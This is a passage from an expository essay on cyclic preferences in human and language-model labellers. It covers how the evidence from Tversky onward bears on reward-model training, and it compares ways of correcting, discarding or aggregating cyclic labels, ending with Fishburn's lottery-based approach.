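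The best-known evidence that people can have cyclic preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which begins with a decision rule that seems sensible but can produce cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' scores are close, the employer picks the more experienced one, and when the scores are far apart, the more intelligent one. Several small differences can add up to a large one, so the employer may prefer B to A and C to B for their experience, but A to C for intelligence.

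The same rule could produce the preferences of labellers 2 and 3. Suppose the four responses have these qualities:

| Response | Accuracy out of 10 | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Best |
| B | 6 | Second |
| C | 7 | Third |
| D | 8 | Worst |

A labeller chooses the more accurate response if the accuracy scores differ by more than two points, and otherwise the better-written one. This labeller prefers A to B, B to C and D, and C to D because of the writing, but prefers C and D to A because of their accuracy. Labellers 2 and 3 give exactly these labels, and anyone who follows the rule will give them every time.

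Tversky used five gambles, a to e, to test whether people behave this way. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The other three were equally spaced between them. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were close together and the better odds when they were far apart.

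He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their answers. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted a participant as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. He tested whether these majority preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight participants violated it, five of them significantly by his test. The first participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%.

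Tversky's second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He screened 36 students, selected 15, and designed sets of five applicants around the size of score difference each student seemed to ignore. The students judged every pair three times. Their majority choices were circular in 30.7% of triples, compared with an expected 19.9% for transitive preferences with random variation and 25% for coin-tossing. One student reached 50%, the highest share possible with five options.

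None of these students had noticed any cycles. When Tversky showed one of them the record, the student replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but after hearing the decision rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

These figures do not show how common cycles are, because Tversky designed the options to produce them and selected participants who seemed likely to have them. He wrote that he was testing whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general. A further test with 36 unscreened students shows how much the options matter. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the gaps in payoff. Meeting the criterion did not prove that a student had a cycle, because it allowed one exception among the neighbouring gambles,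 so a student with the transitive ranking d > e > a > b > c would also have met it.

### Cycles or changing rankings

Tversky's test treats one person's repeated choices like the votes of a group, so it can find a cycle even when each choice follows a consistent ranking. Majority votes among three people with different rankings can form a cycle, and so can the majority choices of one person whose ranking changes between repetitions.

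Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who meets an adviser three times a week. Out of 30 choices for each pair of meeting places, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always chooses the nearer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking changes with the day. Each day's ranking is transitive, but her preferences look cyclic when the choices from all three days are combined.

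They therefore propose a different test. Suppose a person always chooses according to some ranking, but the ranking may vary from one choice to the next. The earlier limit on the votes that transitive labellers can give to the three steps of a cycle then applies to occasions instead of people:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2.

The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes the test. A second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library with probability 0.9, the library over the coffee shop with probability 0.9, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre with probability 0.3. These add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce, even though the second adviser's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

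By this standard, even Tversky's first participant is a doubtful case. The participant chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and e over a in 85%, and these proportions add up to 2.15. But each comes from only 20 choices, so the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, and the excess, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

Tversky's statistics are also disputed. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and others in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider that rankings might change. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) also attributes the controversy to an analysis that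 did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 datasets that each pooled the choices of many participants. In 12, the choice proportions did not match any mixture of rankings, but only four of these violations were statistically significant. Testing 107 datasets at the 5% level would produce about five significant results by chance. They conclude that people's preferences appear to be generally transitive, even in studies designed to elicit cycles.

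However, a pooled dataset can pass this test even if some participants are cyclic. Suppose one participant in ten always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest split evenly on every pair. Each of these three preferences then has a probability of 0.55, and they sum to 1.65, well below the limit. The 107 datasets show that cyclic individuals are rarely needed to explain pooled choices, but not that such individuals are rare, so the datasets are weak evidence about labellers. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on these results because some studies let participants revise earlier answers or asked related questions close together, so the choices may not have been independent.

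Psychologists still disagree about why people's comparisons form cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people ignore some information with explanations in which they weigh all of it.

### What repeated questions can show

A cycle in someone's labels could come from stable cyclic preferences, a mistake by someone with a stable ranking, or a change of ranking between questions. Asking the same questions again can help a developer tell these apart, if they record which answers came from the same sitting.

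Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts two ways of analysing transitivity, and notes that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws from a mixture of preferences anew for each choice. If the adviser's ranking can change between questions in this way, her answers about three pairs will often form a cycle. They never will if she keeps one ranking for a whole day and the student asks about all three pairs on that day.

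The table below gives the probabilities for five imaginary labellers who judge all three pairs among A, B and C in each of two sittings. An error is a judgement opposite to the labeller's real preference, and errors are independent. The labellers who change rankings choose among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B with equal probability.

| Labeller | Same answer when a pair is repeated | Cycle in a sitting | Same cycle next time, after a cycle |
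|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cycle, 20% errors | 68% | 52% | 50% |
| Stable ranking, 20% errors | 68% | 16% | 11% |
| New ranking for every choice | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| New ranking for every sitting | 56% | 0% | None occurs |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Asking labellers about the same pair again cannot distinguish a stable cycle from a stable ranking, since both labellers in the table repeat 68% of their answers. But the labeller with the stable cycle produces cycles more than three times as often as the other, and about half of those cycles recur at the next sitting. Seeing the same cycle in several sittings is therefore good evidence that a labeller has cyclic preferences, while a single sitting is weak evidence whether or not it contains a cycle.

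Pokharel and colleagues make the same distinction when they assess language models. They recommend measuring both consistency within each run and stability between runs, because a method can have one without the other. For example, a method that picks a random ranking for each run is perfectly consistent but unstable, while one that always returns the same cycle is stable but inconsistent.

A developer can average out slips around a stable ranking by collecting more labels, but if a labeller's cycle is stable, more labels will only confirm it.

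### Repeat tests on AI responses

Few preference datasets include repeated answers from the same person to the same question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected such answers while studying whether people like chatbots to use memories about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair used memories about the participant.

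Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". Because of this difference, the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" judgement. The difference is in the expected direction, but with samples this small it could be due to chance. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, before accounting for the answers coming from only ten people.

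We can work out how many cycles this much instability would produce if it came only from slips. Suppose a labeller has a stable ranking of three responses and gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability e. The labels form a cycle if the labeller reverses only the top and bottom responses, or reverses both other pairs but not that one. The probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

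When a labeller with error rate e judges a pair twice, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), twice the probability that a triple forms a cycle. In this study, repeat answers differed 32% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 20% and a cycle in 16% of triples. With four responses, 43% of labellers with this error rate would have at least one cycle, and with nine responses nearly all would.

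These are illustrations, not estimates of a real cycle rate. People probably make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. If the labeller misjudged 20% of comparisons between neighbouring responses and never confused the best with the worst, only 4% of triples would be cyclic. Participants in the study could answer that the responses were about the same, which counts as a failure to choose the same response in a repeat test of this kind. Above all, each comparison had only two responses, so the study could not record a cycle.

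### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

A larger body of evidence comes from numerical ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same people rated identical or similar items on a 100-point scale.

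Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs of ratings in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt and response were identical. They judged that 57% were ratings by people with no real preference and 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot.

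The PluriHarms participants rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half's harm ratings also averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this figure as the shift in the mean caused by filtering in their abstract, but as the difference between the two halves in their results section. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the mean by only about half as much.

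The 18.6% figure is evidence that the choice of whose ratings to keep can change many verdicts, but not that the new verdicts are better. Removing people at random would also change some close verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The link between consistency and high harm ratings may partly come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

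None of these results measure cycles. Someone who gives each response one number has ranked the responses, perhaps with ties, so ratings from a single occasion cannot form a cycle. Ratings of the same item do differ, but noise would produce such differences whether people's underlying preferences formed a ranking or a cycle.

### Using transitivity to check labellers

In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes testing annotators' consistency by having them judge all three pairs in a triple and checking whether their answers form a cycle. This avoids repeated questions, which take time and money and may make people careless.

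Amidei corrects for guessing in the usual way. If a labeller's triples are transitive with frequency p, and guesses would be transitive with frequency p₀, the score is

K = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

When labellers may declare ties, there are 27 possible sets of answers to the three pairs, of which 13 are transitive, so the probability that random guesses are transitive (p₀) is about 0.48. Without ties, p₀ is 0.75, and a labeller with no cycle in 90% of triples scores only 0.6 after correction for chance. Amidei considers the method unsuitable for labels without ties because guesses pass so often. For these labels, checking groups of four responses would be stricter, because guesses would pass half as often.

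Amidei's other reservation, which is harder to overcome, is that the method assumes the annotator applies one fixed criterion, such as grammatical correctness. An annotator asked which response is better overall may compare one pair on grammar and another on fluency, and can produce a cycle without being careless. Most preference labels for language models answer this kind of overall question, so removing every labeller with a cycle could exclude both inattentive labellers and those who weigh several qualities.

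Amidei also suggests saving labels by not asking people to compare A and C once they have preferred A to B and B to C. This would hide any cycles by making every labeller's recorded preferences transitive, as InstructGPT's ranked lists did.

### The missing measurement

No one knows how often an individual's labels on AI responses form cycles. No public dataset appears to contain one person's separate judgements of every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. The usual ways of collecting labels either rule out individual cycles or hide them.

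Measuring the rate would take relatively few labels. If about 10% of triples were cyclic, a sample of roughly 860 triples, each judged by a different person, would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. That takes about 2,600 labels, compared with roughly 42,000 in MultiPref. Repeating the questions in a second sitting would double the number of labels, but would also show how many of the cycles recur.

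How often people's comparisons form cycles probably depends on which responses they compare. Tversky's results suggest that cycles are more likely when responses trade a little of one quality for a little of another than when one response is clearly best. A study of only obviously good and bad responses would therefore provide little evidence about close decisions, where developers most need help from labellers.

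### Cycles built from several criteria

Some research on reward models uses data full of cycles that do not come from a person's choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* to test a model that can represent cyclic preferences. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system had rated each response for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. They then compared different pairs on different criteria, chosen so that the results formed a cycle.

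A labeller can easily produce a cycle by switching criteria between pairs. Suppose three responses rank A > B > C for honesty, but C is more helpful than A. A labeller who compares A with B and B with C on honesty, but C with A on helpfulness, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who judged all three pairs on honesty, or on a fixed weighted average of both criteria, would not produce a cycle.

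The four datasets built in this way contain between 216 and 363 instances each. Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while the new model predicted all of them. The new model can therefore represent cycles, but these results are not evidence of how often cycles occur, because Zhang and colleagues selected the responses and criteria to produce them.

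Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that human preferences "often exhibit intransitive, cyclic patterns", citing Tversky among others. However, Tversky did not set out to measure how often cycles occur. The paper's own test of cyclic preferences uses synthetic data built from UltraFeedback, so it cannot show how often people's comparisons form cycles.

### Cycles in the judgements of language models

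Researchers have much better data on cycles in language models' comparisons than in people's, because a model can easily judge thousands of pairs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and reversed the order of the items.

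In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the models' answers. For example, when forced to choose whom the car should sacrifice, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single one, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people.

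We cannot infer from these results how often human labellers' comparisons form cycles, because a language model may be more sensitive than a person to the wording or order of a question, and its training combines text and feedback from many people. Rates also differ between models. Pokharel and colleagues compared three models on decisions about housing and emergency care, and found that Llama had the fewest cycles within a run and Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs. However, developers who use a language model as the labeller can measure the relevant inconsistency directly by running such tests on their own model before collecting any labels.

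## Replacing cyclic labels by a consistent relation

A developer who thinks a labeller's cycles are mistakes can remove them before merging anyone's labels. Psychologists and economists have devised several methods for this. In the four-response example, some methods put A first, one puts B first, and one leaves the order almost entirely open.

### The nearest ranking

A labeller's nearest ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest of their labels. Nurmi (2014) recounts in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?* that Slater devised this way of choosing a ranking for experiments in which one person judges every pair in a set. Voting theorists later applied it to majority verdicts.

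For labellers 2 and 3, this is B > C > D > A, which reverses only A over B. No other single reversal works, because only that label belongs to all their cycles. The corrected profile is:

| Labeller | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D |
| 2 | B > C > D > A |
| 3 | B > C > D > A |

A beat B by three votes to none in the original labels, but B now beats A by two to one. B is now the majority winner, and pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking B > C > D > A. Pareto optimality requires only that B rank above C and C above D.

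Correcting the labels also hides a violation from a developer who checks the axioms only afterwards. Reward fitting ranked B first with the original labels, although every labeller preferred A to B. It still ranks B first with the corrected labels, whose Borda scores are 8 for B, 5 for C, 3 for A and 2 for D, but this result satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency.

The effect is even stronger without labeller 1. Labellers 2 and 3 both said that A is better than B, but their corrected rankings both put B above A, so Pareto optimality would require the opposite of what both labellers said.

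The usual justification is statistical. If a labeller has a true ranking and every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, the nearest ranking is the most likely true one. It may still be far from certain. If the chance of error is 20% and all 24 rankings are equally likely beforehand, B > C > D > A has only a 31% chance of being labeller 2's true ranking, and the chance that labeller 2 really prefers B to A is about 65%.

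Sometimes there is no single nearest ranking. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one label produces a ranking, so A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B are equally near. Suppose three labellers all have this cycle. Alphabetical tie-breaking gives them all A > B > C, which makes A the unanimous favourite because of its name. Breaking ties at random for each labeller produces a majority winner 7 times in 9, and each response is equally likely to be that winner. In the remaining cases, each labeller gets a different ranking, and the result is the Condorcet cycle from the first section.

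Tied rankings can also differ greatly. Nurmi gives Stob's example with seven options, where two rankings tie for nearest, each contradicting 4 of the 21 comparisons. One option comes first in one ranking and last in the other.

### Correcting everyone at once

Nurmi proposes skipping the individual corrections and choosing the group ranking that contradicts the fewest labels in total. In one of his examples, 11 people prefer x to y by 9 to 2, y to z by 9 to 2, and z to x by 6 to 5. At least two of them must be cyclic, because the three preferences in the cycle received 24 votes and 11 transitive people could give them at most 22, two each. If we keep only the majority preference for each pair, three rankings tie, since each contradicts one of those preferences. If we count every label, x > y > z contradicts 10 and every other ranking contradicts at least 16.

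In the four-response example, A > B > C > D contradicts four labels and B > C > D > A contradicts five, so correcting everyone at once puts A first, whereas correcting each labeller separately puts B first. But correcting everyone at once does not guarantee Pareto optimality. If labellers like 2 and 3 together outnumber those like labeller 1 by more than three to one, B > C > D > A contradicts fewer labels, even though everyone still prefers A to B.

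*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to language models that act as judges. When GPT-4o compared ten responses to the same task, its preferences contained a cycle for 64% of the programming tasks and 38% of the mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues add up the judges' preferences, then eliminate all cycles by removing the set of preferences with the smallest total weight that is enough to do so. Finding that set can take very long, so they use an approximation.

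Removing cycles from a single judge's preferences raised the average score of the responses it selected by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points across five benchmarks. For three small judges combined, the average rose from 54.9% to 56.1%. Most of these tasks have answers that can be checked, so it is reasonable to treat a cycle as an error. The paper's theoretical guarantee likewise assumes that there is a true order and that each judge reverses any given preference in it with a probability below one half. Labels about tact or tone have no answer key, so nobody can check in this way whether a correction improved them.

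### Letting repeated answers decide

The nearest ranking treats all labels as equally reliable. In *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) instead ask each question several times and give priority to the most stable answers. They developed the method while studying treatment choices for patients with cancer of the larynx.

The method starts with the preferences that were the same every time and adds everything that follows from them by transitivity. It then adds the less stable preferences, most stable first, and reverses any that contradict what is already there. If someone prefers A to B and B to C every time, but C to A only two times out of three, the result is A > B > C.

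Suppose labeller 2 judges every pair three times. If only the preference for A over B varies across the three judgements, the method gives B > C > D > A, the nearest ranking. If only the preferences for C and D over A vary, it gives A > B > C > D. This ranking reverses two preferences instead of one, but they are the two that labeller 2 was unsure about.

Three repetitions may not be enough to identify reliable labels. If a labeller answers a question correctly 80% of the time, three identical answers are 64 times as likely to be all correct as all wrong. At 60%, they are only 3.4 times as likely. If the stable preferences form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data because the cycle may be genuine.

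### The transitive core

A more cautious approach is to discard doubtful preferences without replacing them. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a complete set of one person's pairwise choices, in which x ≿ y means that the person finds x at least as good as y. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z,

z ≿ x implies z ≿ y, and y ≿ z implies x ≿ z.

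When there are no ties, the core drops "x over y" exactly when the labeller also prefers y to some z and that z to x, so that the three labels form a cycle. The remaining labels are always transitive, but they may leave many pairs unordered.

For labellers 2 and 3, the two cycles of three contain every label except C over D, so the core keeps only that label. C over D is also in a cycle of four, but it stays in the core because no single third response forms a cycle with C and D.

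Nishimura proves that the core is the only method that satisfies six axioms. One of them, prudence, forbids inferring a preference for x over y if the person's choices show only the opposite. The nearest ranking violates prudence whenever it reverses a label. Alphabetical tie-breaking violates another axiom, neutrality, which requires that the names of the options not affect the result.

This caution can mean losing many labels. In one of Nishimura's examples, someone ranks N options consistently except that they choose the worst over the best. The nearest ranking reverses only that choice, while the core drops every comparison that involves the best or worst option, which with nine responses is 15 of the 36 labels. Labellers 2 and 3 are the same example with four responses, since they follow B > C > D > A except that they prefer A to B.

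Adding responses can make the core drop more labels. Labellers 2 and 3 could have produced their labels by choosing the better-written response unless the accuracy scores differ by more than two points. If we add a fifth response with perfect accuracy and the worst writing, a labeller who follows this rule prefers D (8 out of 10 for accuracy) to the new response, but prefers the new response to C (7 out of 10). The core then drops C over D and keeps only the preference for the new response over A, even though the labeller has not changed any earlier answer.

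The core does better with ties. Suppose a labeller who cannot see small differences calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. The core gives A > B > C, because A beats C while B only ties with C, and B ties with A while C loses to A. Nishimura proves that, with a wide enough range of options, the core recovers the full underlying order of anyone who overlooks differences below a fixed size.

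The method requires a label for every pair. If a labeller prefers C to A and A to B but has not compared C with B, the definition drops the preference for A over B even though there is no cycle. Nishimura shows that no method satisfies all six axioms when labels may be missing, and leaves finding a reliable alternative as an open problem.

### What unordered pairs mean for the axioms

After this correction, labeller 1 still orders all six pairs, but labellers 2 and 3 order only C and D. If a preference is unanimous only when every labeller holds it, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's definition, Pareto optimality requires only that C rank above D. Half of the 24 possible rankings satisfy this. No response is the first choice of more than half of the labellers, so majority consistency doesn't rule out any ranking.

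Xiao and colleagues' definition ignores missing labels. Nobody now contradicts labeller 1, so all six pairs are unanimous and the axiom requires A > B > C > D. Ordinary reward fitting also produces this ranking if any penalty on large rewards is small, because it uses only the labels it receives, and the eight that remain all fit labeller 1's ranking. A developer who removes doubtful labels to stay neutral may be letting one person decide the ranking.

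Correcting the group's verdicts instead of each labeller's labels does not avoid the problem. Nishimura proves that the core of a majority relation keeps every unanimous preference, but the proof assumes transitive voters. In the example, the majority verdicts match labeller 2's labels, so the core keeps C over D and loses the other three unanimous preferences.

A developer could also keep both the core and the original labels. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person by two relations. The first is transitive and covers the comparisons the person finds easy. The second is complete, so it covers all their pairwise choices, and it may contain cycles. The developer could then apply Pareto optimality to the easy comparisons and use the rest only to choose among the Pareto-optimal rankings.

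### Asking for the best of several responses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never picks y when x is also available.

This relation cannot contain a cycle if we know what the person picks from every finite set. Suppose it contained the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A. The person must pick something from {A, B, C}. Picking A contradicts C over A, picking B contradicts A over B, and picking C contradicts B over C. The same argument works for longer cycles.

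Pairwise labels alone give no such guarantee. If a developer has asked only about pairs, "never picks y when x is available" means only "preferred x to y", so the relation has the same cycles as the labels. Asking for the best of A, B and C breaks the cycle among those three, but even a complete set of best-of-three answers can leave a longer cycle. If labeller 2 picks A from {A, B, C}, D from {A, B, D}, C from {A, C, D} and B from {B, C, D}, the cycle A over B over C over D over A survives, and only a choice from all four responses breaks it.

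Asking about every set takes 11 questions for four responses and 502 for nine, but a developer may need far fewer. In the example, it may be enough to also ask labeller 2 which of the four responses is best. If the answer is A, the preferences for C and D over A are no longer unambiguous, and the only ranking that fits the remaining preferences is A > B > C > D. If the answer is B, only the preference for A over B is no longer unambiguous, and the rest fit B > C > D > A. If the answer is C or D, one cycle remains and the developer has to ask about three of the responses.

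The same question can change the nearest ranking. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes using the ranking closest to a person's choices as a guide to what is good for that person. For each choice, it counts the available options ranked above the one picked, and the nearest ranking is the one with the lowest total. With pairs, the total is the number of labels the ranking contradicts. If labeller 2 picks A from all four responses, B > C > D > A has a total of four, one for the label A over B and three for the new answer. A > B > C > D has a total of two and becomes the nearest ranking.

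The two approaches can disagree. Apesteguia and Ballester describe someone who usually faces easy pairs and chooses x over y and y over z. On rare occasions, the same person chooses z over x, and chooses y when all three are available. The closest ranking is x > y > z because it fits the frequent choices. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ignores how often each choice occurred and places z above x, because the person never picked x when z was available.

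A developer could instead ask labellers for a full ranking from the start, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Labellers 2 and 3 would then have to resolve their own cycles. If they submitted A > B > C > D, everyone would agree, and if they submitted B > C > D > A, B would be the majority winner. However, Maas and colleagues see pairwise questions' ability to reveal genuine cycles as an advantage. They also argue that people find direct ranking harder because it is further from everyday experience.

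### Excluding or down-weighting labellers

The simplest way to remove cycles is to exclude every labeller whose preferences are cyclic. In the example, this leaves only labeller 1, and all the axioms then require A > B > C > D. If 997 more people had the same preferences as labellers 2 and 3, a developer who did this would discard 999 of the 1,000 labellers.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting ratings by people who have no real preference, but keeping ratings that reflect unsettled preferences and interpreting them with caution. Excluding every inconsistent person would be drastic, since the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the pairs of near-identical items that they rated. Screening people in advance would not help much, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency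 among PluriHarms participants.

Someone with a stable cycle would pass repeat tests, which check for inattention, so a developer who wants to exclude people for cycles needs a different test.

Down-weighting is less drastic, but the choice of weight can decide the outcome. If labeller 1 has a weight of 1 and labellers 2 and 3 each have a weight of w, then labeller 1 has more than half the total weight when w is below one half, so A is the majority winner and reward fitting puts A first. When w is above one half, there is no majority winner and reward fitting puts B first. Pareto optimality requires A > B > C > D for any positive weight, because weights do not affect whether everyone agrees. Using the coefficient of consistence as the weight would exclude labellers 2 and 3, since both score zero.

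### Splitting one labeller into several orderings

Instead of correcting a cycle, a developer can explain it as a mixture of consistent rankings. Chawla and colleagues do this for language models. In their model, each ordering k has a weight π_k and its own scores r_k, and the chance that response y beats response z is

P(y beats z) = Σ over k of π_k · [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(r_k(y) − r_k(z))].

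For each comparison, the judge draws an ordering at random according to the weights. It then decides by a coin toss with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with that ordering's scores.

Fitting this model takes many repeated comparisons. Taking the weights into account, Chawla and colleagues found the equivalent of about 4.9 orderings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices of whom a driverless car should sacrifice, and only one in Gemma 4 31B's. The higher figure is less certain, because the method worked well on artificial data with up to four orderings but less well with five. They also found about 2.6 orderings in human choices, but those data pool many people, so they do not show whether any one person has more than one ordering.

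A single set of labels is not enough to identify the orderings. Labeller 2's labels match the majority verdicts of either of these groups of three:

| Group | Orderings | Pairs on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| First | A > B > C > D; B > C > D > A; C > D > A > B | C over D |
| Second | C > A > B > D; D > A > B > C; B > C > D > A | None |

Suppose the developer replaces labellers 2 and 3 with one of these groups and gives each ordering a third of a vote per labeller. With the first group, A gets one first-place vote from labeller 1 and a third of a vote from each of the other two. That gives A 5/3 votes out of three, which is a majority. With the second group, A gets only labeller 1's first-place vote, and there is no majority winner. In both cases, A beats every other response head to head, because the split reduces the votes for C over A from 2 to 4/3, while A over C gets 5/3. Unequal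 weights could change this result, and the labels do not determine the weights either.

### Different corrections, different winners

The table compares what the axioms require in the four-response example after each treatment. If a labeller leaves a pair unordered, they count as supporting neither response. The response a labeller picks as the best of all four counts as their first choice.

| Treatment of labellers 2 and 3 | What remains of their preferences | Pareto optimality requires | Majority axioms require |
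|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six labels | A > B > C > D | Nothing |
| Nearest ranking | B > C > D > A | B > C > D | B > C > D > A |
| Transitive core | C over D | C above D | Nothing |
| Unambiguous choice, if both pick A as best | All but C over A and D over A | A > B > C > D | A first |
| Unambiguous choice, if both pick B as best | All but A over B | B > C > D | B first |
| Exclusion | Nothing | A > B > C > D | A > B > C > D |
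| First group of orderings, equal weights | Three rankings each | C above D | A > B > C > D |

Whether A or B ranks first depends on which labels the developer treats as mistakes. B ranks first if the developer rejects "A over B", and A ranks first if the developer rejects both "C over A" and "D over A". The nearest ranking puts B first only because that requires reversing one label instead of two.

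With 999 labellers like 2 and 3 and one like labeller 1, the original labels still lead to A > B > C > D, as does excluding the cyclic labellers. The nearest rankings still put B first, and the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels overall now does too. Splitting the cyclic labellers into equally weighted orderings no longer produces a winner, because C beats A by 666 votes to 334 and the majority preference is cyclic again.

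## Choosing a probability distribution instead of a ranking

A developer who does not want to correct or discard cyclic labels can keep them all and give up the ranking. A language model draws each answer at random from a probability distribution over responses, which economists call a lottery, so it does not need a ranking. The developer could train the model directly to have a good distribution.

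Arrow suggested in 1951 that a concept of rationality covering probability distributions might resolve his paradox. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that it does if the group's preferences no longer have to be transitive. Their proof also covers people with cyclic preferences.

### A number for each pair

A reward model gives each response one number, and the differences between these numbers must add up to zero around a cycle. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn avoided this restriction in 1982 by giving each pair of responses its own number, φ(y, z). It is positive if the person prefers y to z, and φ(z, y) = −φ(y, z). Averaging extends it to lotteries p and q:

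φ(p, q) = Σ over responses y and z of p(y) · q(z) · φ(y, z).

The person prefers p to q if the result is positive. Fishburn called this skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Ordinary expected utility is the special case where φ(y, z) is a difference u(y) − u(z).

Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and each preference has the value 1. Compare A with a lottery that gives each response a probability of one third. The lottery draws C, which beats A, as often as it draws B, which loses to A, so the average preference between A and the lottery is zero. The same holds for B and C, so no lottery beats this one.

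Every other lottery q over the three responses loses to A, B or C. The value of A against q is q(B) − q(C), the value of B is q(C) − q(A), and the value of C is q(A) − q(B). These add up to zero and are all zero only when q is the even lottery, so for any other q at least one is positive, and that response beats q. The even lottery is therefore the only one that nothing beats, and in that sense it is the labeller's unique best choice. The labeller doesn't strictly prefer it to A, B or C, which Brandl and Brandt acknowledge is unusual for a unique best option.

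In the four-response example, the best lottery for labellers 2 and 3 also gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. It gives D zero probability because D beats A but loses to B and C.

### Preferring the more probable winner

If every preference has the value 1, a person prefers the lottery that is more likely to supply the better response when we draw one response from each. This rule ignores how much better one response is than another. Someone who ranks A > B > C would prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, even if C is dangerous advice and A is only slightly better than B.

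The rule can also give a perfectly consistent person cyclic preferences over lotteries. Labeller 1 ranks A > B > C > D. Consider these three options:

| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| r | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

Labeller 1 prefers p to q because q yields D 60% of the time. They prefer q to r because q supplies the better response 40% of the time and r only 36%. But they prefer r to p because r yields B 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt call this cycle the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox and cite a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence of such preferences in people.

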